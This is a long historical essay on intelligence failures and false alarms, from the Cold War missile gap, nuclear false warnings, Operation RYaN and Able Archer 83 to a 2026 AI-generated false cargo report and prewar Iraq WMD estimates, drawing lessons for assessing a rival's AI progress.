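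Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961, soon after Kennedy took office, he and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had concluded that the idea of a missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and that the United States was ahead. McNamara said as much to reporters at a background briefing. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the resulting controversy as the new administration's first embarrassment. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara later blamed the myth on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread it.

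### From the U-2 to Corona

The CIA began flying U-2s over the Soviet Union in 1956. The flights photographed the two main missile test centres well but missed most of the places where the Soviets might deploy ICBMs. The CIA made only 24 flights, and Eisenhower suspended them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. They ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. One of his targets was Plesetsk in northern Russia, which turned out to be the only base for the SS-6.

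By then a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It could confirm only the known test range, and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 ICBMs would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that would have been difficult to conceal. The Air Force answered that reconnaissance had not yet covered the right places. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, suggested that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Nobody could refute this from the photographs, because a well-hidden missile would not appear in them.

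Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, changed the argument because it covered far more ground than the U-2. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined, though they were less sharp. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had also learned that launch sites in the field looked like those at the test ranges, so photo interpreters knew what to look for. The interpreters found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, and many of the suspected sites were empty.

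The 200 launchers that the Air Force had forecast would have filled 25 complexes of eight, the size that analysts assumed for the sites then under construction. If each complex had a 50% chance of being in the photographs, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 0.2%. This calculation is rough, because coverage was not really random and two of the five complexes found were in places that nobody had suspected. Still, finding so few would have been very unlikely if the forecast had been correct.

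Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also told his British and American handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone was not enough, since he might have been mistaken or a plant, and in June the CIA still estimated that there were 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. It lowered that estimate because of photographs taken that summer.

In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated 21 September 1961, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The upper figure allowed for any bases the satellites had missed. Even the lower figure was more than twice the true number, but the error no longer mattered much, because a force of either size could not have disarmed the United States. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, this time based largely on the sites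 under construction and the time needed to finish them. The actual number was 91.

### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the American mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The CIA's missile analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. According to Prados, Khrushchev could check how well the bluff was working because a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the NIEs.

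Records of Soviet leadership meetings suggest that Khrushchev was bluffing from weakness. The historian Timothy Naftali, another of the JFK Library panellists, says that they show no plan for a first strike and a real fear of an American one. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut his conventional forces, spend more on consumer goods, and put his military hopes in missiles that would take years to develop. He needed to look strong in the meantime. (Saddam Hussein later had similar reasons for leaving his enemies unsure what weapons he had.)

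The bluff gained Khrushchev prestige and some time, and it made Western leaders take his threats over Berlin more seriously, but it did not get him the city. His first ultimatum lapsed in 1959 when the NATO allies held together, and Kennedy refused to give way to the second in 1961.

After 1957 the Americans started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once to counter the missiles Khrushchev claimed to have. The build-up continued after they discovered their mistake, as the Manhattan Project had continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed. Kaplan says that when McNamara prepared his first budget, the White House wanted 600 of the new Minuteman ICBMs, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and Strategic Air Command 10,000. McNamara chose 1,000 and told Kennedy that he could not get the Chiefs to accept fewer. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the United States had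 170 ICBMs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. The Soviet Union had 38 launchers that summer.

The Kennedy administration publicly exposed the Soviet bluff on 21 October 1961, when Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was the stronger side. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Gilpatric later said that it was meant partly for Moscow, because of Berlin, and partly for the NATO allies.

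Naftali argues that the speech left Khrushchev without a security strategy, since his old one had depended on the Americans not finding out how little he had. Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible, and set out to deter the United States by putting pressure on it around the world. Naftali believes that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. Geography supports the link, since the Soviets had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe from Soviet soil but could reach American cities only from somewhere closer, such as Cuba. But Naftali accepts that Khrushchev had other reasons for what he did in 1962, and nobody can say whether he would have sent missiles to Cuba if Gilpatric had not given the speech.

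Kennedy could have told Khrushchev privately, through a back channel that his brother Robert already ran. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested this. Prados thinks a private approach might have led to arms control, but that Kennedy was not ready for it before Cuba. But Naftali points out that Kennedy had already offered the Soviets a more generous test-ban deal in secret than in public.

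### How much Eisenhower knew

According to Kaplan, Eisenhower had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out in 1958 what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old NIEs and found that they had relied on assumptions such as a second Bison factory, which the Soviets never built. After that, Eisenhower felt safe in resisting the new alarm about missiles. When Senator Symington complained to him that August, he replied that the senator's informants could not know everything their superiors knew. Kaplan's account is more modest than some others, in which Eisenhower knew all along that there was no missile gap and kept quiet to protect the U-2.

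Eisenhower had good grounds to doubt the missile gap, but no proof. The U-2 never showed how many ICBMs the Soviets had deployed, and Naftali stresses that no agency could give a president a hard number before the satellites. Eisenhower's officials mostly argued that the number did not matter. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported their claim that American bombers could already "destroy everything". That was a fair reply to anyone counting missiles, but it did not address the Gaither committee's worry that the bombers might never get off the ground.

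The agencies later erred in the other direction. In the 1960s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they tended to forecast too few Soviet missiles because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American build-up. Critics of those forecasts eventually secured an outside review of the evidence, known as Team B.

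## False nuclear warnings and the war scare of 1983

American intelligence agencies took four years to find out that the missile gap did not exist, but officers watching for a missile attack had only minutes to find an error. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems gave false warnings of attack, and each time people rejected them before anyone fired. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also searched the West for signs of a coming first strike. That search had no natural end, so it resembles watching a rival's AI more closely than the false alarms do.

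By 1979 the United States had two main ways to detect a missile attack. Infrared satellites picked up the heat of rockets at launch, which gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory, though missiles from submarines off the American coast could arrive much sooner. Ground radars picked up the missiles later in flight. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, combined the data at its headquarters in Colorado and passed the result to Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon. The satellites and radars were working normally during the best-known false warnings of 1979 and 1980, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces to NORAD's computers.

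### A test attack on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at all three command centres showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the display looked like an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles at once, which is what American planners expected in a real attack.

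NORAD had been testing one of its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Press reports wrongly said that a man had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused the money.

NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Meanwhile, officers at SAC and the Pentagon checked data that came directly from the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computer. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that these officers had noticed the contradictions within sixty seconds. Participants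 in an emergency conference call judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

Kimball (2019) writes that the alarm put American bombers and missiles on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown had the classified reports, but he also had an interest in playing the incident down.

### The failed chip, June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards a large number. NORAD's computer routinely sent messages reporting "000" missiles, but a fault had replaced some of the zeroes with twos. SAC's bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied for take-off, and its counterpart in the Pacific took off.

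The check was the same as in November. According to the fact sheet prepared for Carter, sensors connected directly to the command centres showed no sign of missiles, and NORAD headquarters saw nothing unusual. SAC told its crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft.

Probably the best-known story of a false alarm comes from this night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter,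 Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

Gates attributes the calls to the exercise tape, and the National Security Archive at first dated them to November 1979. Kimball dates them to 3 June, which fits better. The June alarm came at night, and a computer turning zeroes into twos would produce numbers like 2,200. A later Archive posting also quotes Odom calling the June conference call "eerie".

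NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June they generated almost the same warning. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Investigators blamed a chip costing 46 cents. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

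### How often the alarm sounded

These were the worst cases among many. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, counted 3,703 routine alarms in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 that officers had to assess as possible attacks. NORAD later released yearly totals of 1,544 routine alarms and 78 possible attacks for 1979, and 3,815 and 149 for 1980. In many of the routine alarms, the sensors had correctly detected something harmless, such as a Soviet test launch.

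At least four warnings in those eighteen months led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president. Two were the warnings of 9 November and 3 June. A third, on 3 October 1979, was about a missile from a submarine off Oregon, but according to Hart and Goldwater, a radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom, who was on the call, found it "chilling" and wondered how to spend his remaining four or five minutes. The fourth came in March 1980, when the Soviets launched several real missiles from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, and the area that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

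### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that a missile had left a base in the United States, and then signalled four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were already high after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard.

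A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars could not detect it for roughly the first half of its flight. Petrov therefore had to report before radar, the best independent check, was available. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained to the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts the incident, that he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new and, he thought, had been rushed into service. The radars later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

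Most of what is known about that night comes from Petrov, who admitted he had not been sure. Popular accounts say he saved the world, but in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several sources. The mission was probably right about the formal procedure, but if Petrov had reported a real attack, Soviet leaders would have had perhaps ten minutes to decide and good reasons to expect the worst.

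Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would not have worked in November 1979, because the screens showed exactly the kind of attack that officers had prepared for. They could tell that the display was wrong only by checking the sensors.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

The argument would have failed again on 25 January 1995, for a different reason. Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew higher than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and on Russian radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long worried that an attack might open with one missile that exploded high above the country and blinded its radars, so a single rocket did not reassure them. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached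 the radar crews.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. According to the usual Western account, he had less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. After about eight minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. In *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001), the early-warning specialist Geoffrey Forden argues that Russia's satellites also helped to rule out an attack by showing that no missiles were leaving American silos. How close Yeltsin came to ordering a strike is disputed, but there is no evidence that he seriously considered it.

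### Did the safeguards work?

Brown thought the November alarm had vindicated the system. Its designers had given officers several independent ways to get the sensor data and left the final judgment to people, and both precautions had worked. After the June alarms, he warned Carter to expect more malfunctions but promised there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He draws on the theory of "normal accidents", according to which complicated, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw, whatever safeguards their designers add. He argues that the same false alarms could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also finds that officials learned little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator for faults in the whole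 system's design. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had written in 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The record gives each of them some support. NORAD did learn something between the two incidents, since it launched no fighters in June. But Brown had told Carter in November that there was no longer any chance of a recurrence, which was true only of that particular error. Handling 147 possible attacks without disaster is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 2% each time. The decades since without a disaster have lowered that upper limit considerably, but a count of successes cannot be used to predict how the system would perform under conditions it has rarely faced.

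Sagan's point about crises is the strongest part of his case, because a crisis raises the base rate of attack. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred and never misses an attack. If the chance of attack on a calm day is one in a million, an alarm raises it to only about one in ten thousand. If a crisis has already raised the chance to 1%, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. Most of the known American alarms came on calm days, when disbelief was the sensible response, but Petrov's came at a time of high tension.

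The precautions can also alarm the other side. In November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers starting their engines might raise their own alert, with each side then reacting to the other. A Pentagon official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

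### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered a worldwide effort to detect the preparations. The operation was called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of the early evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence and later published some of Moscow's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew.

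In February 1983 KGB headquarters in Moscow sent its London office a list of indicators to watch. Officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, and to watch the movements of senior officials and their families. They were also to look for mass slaughter of cattle and for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. The KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators by the mid-1980s, according to East German records that the Wilson Center published in *Forecasting Nuclear War* (2014).

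False alarms accumulate across a long list of signs just as they do over repeated checks. Even if each sign had only a 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about 95% of such weeks would contain at least one. The list could still have been useful if the KGB had known how often each sign occurred in peacetime, but working that out for hundreds of signs in many countries was an enormous job.

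The officers' incentives made matters worse. Gordievsky says that his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and criticised offices that sent too little. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. If officers send the same report whether or not an attack is coming, the report carries no information, however many offices send it. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, wrote in his memoirs that he thought the exercise a waste of time, but his service took part.

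The KGB also had a computer model that weighed some 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model fixed the strength of the United States at 100. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, or preferably 70, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The model rested on the premise that a state with a large enough lead would be tempted to strike first. But a stagnating Soviet economy would lower the score as surely as an American build-up, and neither would show that the United States intended to attack. A government that kept a similar index of its own AI against a rival's would run the same risk of mistaking its own decline for the rival's aggression.

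### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs in Western Europe rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise was annual, but in 1983 it used new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet leaders also feared that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in West Germany could destroy their command centres with only a few minutes' warning. During the exercise, according to Gordievsky, Moscow told its offices abroad that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue.

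The advisory board argued in its review that this was dangerous. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise, and some of them prepared aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert. The board thought he had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". It concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

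American analysts had concluded otherwise in a special estimate in 1984, judging that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war and were expressing alarm largely to stop the new missiles. Several historians have since agreed. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet-bloc intelligence followed Able Archer closely and knew that it was an exercise. He also argues that RYaN was still being developed in 1983 and could not have driven a crisis. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a deputy chief of the Soviet general staff, later told an American journalist that he did not remember the exercise. The Soviet bloc also had an independent source at NATO headquarters, the East German spy Rainer Rupp, who reported no preparations for war.

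The sceptics have the stronger case about the Kremlin. Nobody has produced a record showing that Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent in those days, let alone that any of them considered striking first. But the alert among the air units seems to have been real. In 2021 State Department historians published a letter in which Perroots wrote that the Soviet air army in Poland had received orders that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. If Perroots had responded with an alert of his own, each side would have had some real military preparations to fear.

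### A Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began when an analyst asked an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says the information came from Special Operations Command Pacific. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as an intelligence report, so the mistake reached commanders in a finished report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship,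 and military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the planned boarding, somebody examined the report more closely. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated it, while other summaries credit unnamed officials. The commanders called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

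CNN relied on anonymous sources and did not learn what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the American command in the region did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In early October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the incident as not independently verified. The sources agree on the main points, so the outline is probably right, but it remains unclear who caught the error and how.

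It is more doubtful that the incident nearly caused a war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* in The Intercept, writes that it could have led to human extinction. In an earlier case, in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and its navy shadowed the ship for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, which it did not get, but there was no fighting. However, China had agreed to that search, and an armed boarding during a regional war would have been riskier.

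Unlike the warning officers of 1979, the commanders in 2026 had no separate sensor that could see inside the containers. Asking where the report had come from was the check that worked. Such a check can fail if every analyst is under pressure to work faster, as TechSpot reports American analysts are. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

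### When nothing happens

A false missile warning is exposed within about half an hour, because real missiles would have exploded by then. A false report about a ship's cargo can last until somebody opens the containers. But a true report that a rival has secretly made a breakthrough in AI need not be followed by any particular event at any particular time. The rival may be testing the system, hiding it or waiting for a good moment to use it, so a month in which nothing happens does not show that the report is false.

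Half an hour of silence takes the probability of a missile attack practically to zero, but suspicion of a dangerous AI system could fade much more slowly. As a rough illustration, suppose an alarm leaves a government with a 30% belief that its rival has such a system, and that the system would have a 90% chance of staying hidden in any given month. After one quiet month, the belief falls only to about 28%, and after a quiet year it is still about 11%. Fear of an attack with no expected date can also last for years. Under RYaN, the KGB kept looking for signs of an attack until 1991, although none came in 1983 or any later year.

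The lack of a deadline also has an advantage, since a government that fears a rival's AI need not decide in six minutes. It can look for a second source, question the first one and ask who wrote the report. Brzezinski had time for two more phone calls, which were enough to show that the warning was false. But the government will use the time only if it believes it has some. A forecast that the chance to stop the rival will soon pass can create a deadline, although that deadline is an estimate, unlike a missile's flight time.

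## Iraq's missing weapons and the war of 2003

None of the false warnings of the Cold War led to an attack. But in March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq, saying that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had in fact destroyed nearly all of those weapons and ended its nuclear programme more than ten years earlier.

### The estimate of October 2002

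In September 2002, with Congress about to debate war, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, and they finished this one in under three weeks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004), in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, reports that officials took much of the text from older papers, agreed on it in one day-long meeting, and skipped the outside review. An official who helped oversee the work told the committee that outside experts would only have been "an amen chorus" that agreed with the estimate.

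In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". They believed it had mobile factories for germ weapons and perhaps 500 tons of chemical agents. Most of the agencies also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. They gave some of the main judgments a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is rather than how likely the event is. They had high confidence both that Iraq possessed the banned weapons and that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs".

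The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was blunter. A comparison by the Australian Parliament shows that its editors cut the words "we judge" from the opening sentence and removed an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

### Aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, made of a very strong alloy, and they obtained samples after authorities overseas seized a shipment. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought them poorly suited to centrifuges and matched them to an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made. But the Army's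 National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, judged them a poor choice for rockets.

The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Department of Energy. It noted that Iraq was ordering many tubes and making unusually little effort to hide the purchases. In other cases, CIA analysts argued that Iraq would use front companies only to buy goods for banned weapons. The Senate committee found that Iraq also used them to buy innocent goods, because UN approval was slow and secret deals made it easier for officials to take a cut.

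President Bush later appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to investigate the failure. According to its *Report to the President* (Robb–Silberman commission, 2005), every agency except the State Department's bureau agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but for different reasons. Most found the tubes compelling and gave little weight to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes but counted as evidence the reports about African uranium, some purchases of magnets and machinery, and the movements of Iraqi nuclear scientists. A reader who saw only how many agencies agreed would have thought the evidence stronger than any of the agencies did.

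### An informant and a forgery

The claim about mobile germ factories came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had gone to Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. German intelligence questioned him and passed about a hundred reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but would not let American officers interview him. The only American known to have met him before the war was a doctor, who thought Curveball might have a hangover.

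Curveball described lorries driving in and out of a building, but satellite photographs showed a wall across their path. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They also believed that other informants supported Curveball's story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of these informants a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew that informant's reporting, and the agencies used it in the NIE. The Robb–Silberman commission concluded that Curveball had made up his story, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

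Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. After the invasion, American troops found two suspicious trailers, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a paper posted by the National Security Archive that these were such factories. Investigators later concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

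A foreign intelligence service reported that Niger planned to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. The agencies mentioned this in the NIE but left it out of the key judgments, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called the African claims "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at its Tuwaitha site, which international inspectors visited every year, so a secret purchase would have made sense only to evade them. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush cited British intelligence that Saddam had sought uranium in Africa. A week later, Washington gave the documents behind the Niger report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Its staff soon saw that they were forgeries, partly because one letter dated 2000 carried the signature of a minister who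 had left office years before.

### What the inspectors found

In November 2002 Saddam let UN inspectors return after nearly four years away, and they could check sites in person. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". His inspectors agreed with the Department of Energy about the tubes. Hans Blix, who ran the chemical, biological and missile inspections, had found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began to destroy the missiles. Blix could not account for all of Iraq's old stocks, and said he needed months, though not years, to finish.

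This evidence had little effect on American analysts. According to the Senate committee, the NIE had named a vaccine institute as a germ weapons plant, but inspectors who visited it found no such work there. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraq's skill at deception. The CIA likewise suggested that Iraq had fooled the IAEA about the tubes.

Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought three months of inspections would have a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. Finding none should have lowered the analyst's confidence to about 67%, or to 44% if the chance of finding them was 80%. An analyst who assumed Iraq could hide everything would have stayed at 80% whatever the inspectors reported. The agencies never revised their estimate to account for the inspections, and the invasion began on 20 March.

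After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of experts, to look for the weapons. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that he had found remnants of programmes but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the full findings a year later. In *Regime Strategic Intent* and the accompanying chapters, the Survey Group concluded that in 1991 Saddam had ended the nuclear programme and destroyed his undeclared chemical stocks. It also concluded that he had given up the biological programme by 1996 and that the tubes were for rockets.

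The Survey Group also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended. The agencies had therefore been largely right about his ambitions, but they wrongly assumed that he was already acting on them, when he thought ending the sanctions was more important.

### The lesson of 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the war, inspectors and defectors revealed one "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". Iraq had tried several methods of enriching uranium and hidden all of them. This underestimate helped lead to the later overestimate of Iraq's weapons, much as underestimating Soviet progress towards a first bomb had helped lead to the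 overestimate of Soviet missiles known as the missile gap.

For years afterwards the agencies remained fairly careful. In 1997 they thought that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, but admitted that they could not tell whether it had already begun. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a bomb. But their sources had become much worse since 1998, when the UN inspectors they had relied on heavily left Iraq. They now had to make do with satellite photographs, scraps of information about Iraqi purchases, and exiles.

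By 2002, the Robb–Silberman commission reports, analysts feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". Having also failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agencies were even more afraid of missing another threat. In 1990 they had taken the lack of evidence to mean that Iraq had no programme, but in 2002 they took it to mean that Iraq was hiding one. The Senate committee called the resulting belief "a hypothesis in search of evidence". Analysts found such evidence in Iraq's attempts to buy dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, because a person who expected a weapons programme could see signs of one in almost any machine tool. Advanced AI chips are also dual-use, and an order for them does not reveal what the buyer will train.

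### Why Saddam did not prove it

Saddam could not easily save himself by proving that Iraq had disarmed, because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed weapons hidden from the inspectors and kept too few records of doing so. In 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted to much that it had previously denied. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. But the Survey Group notes that, in the case of the missile programme, the inspectors could not verify the claims and became more suspicious of whatever Iraq admitted.

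In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) used captured Iraqi records to explain how the regime saw its position. Revealing more about its past programmes would show that it had lied and make the end of sanctions less likely, but sanctions would also stay if it went on denying everything. By 2002, a new confession would also strengthen the case for war. American policy gave Saddam little reason to take the risk. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the UN should lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

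Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the regime had much more trouble getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. These officials had spent years hiding things, and they could not easily tell whether a new order to be open was sincere. Some efforts to comply looked like more concealment. Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Kevin Woods and two colleagues, who studied the regime's records for the American military, concluded in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that Iraq was by then trying to clear away traces of its old programmes before the inspectors arrived.

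An older explanation is that Saddam bluffed. He feared Iran, which he had fought for eight years, and he may have hoped that doubts about his weapons would keep it away. After his capture he told his FBI interrogator something like this, and the Survey Group found that senior Iraqis considered Iran their main enemy. Bluffing probably explains some of his evasions in the 1990s, but it fits the last months before the war less well. Unlike Khrushchev, who had boasted of missiles he did not have, Saddam's government in 2002 denied having the weapons and let the inspectors in. Duelfer later called the decision to let them in a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stocks (PBS, 2004). The denials were true, but after a decade of false ones the Americans had little reason to believe them.

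### What the inquiries found

The official US and British inquiries largely agree about the analytic errors. The Senate committee found that the agencies had overstated most of their main judgments or had too little evidence for them. It blamed "group think", in which people adjust their opinions to match what they think the group believes. The Robb–Silberman commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments on Iraq's weapons, and faulted them for not telling readers how much they had assumed.

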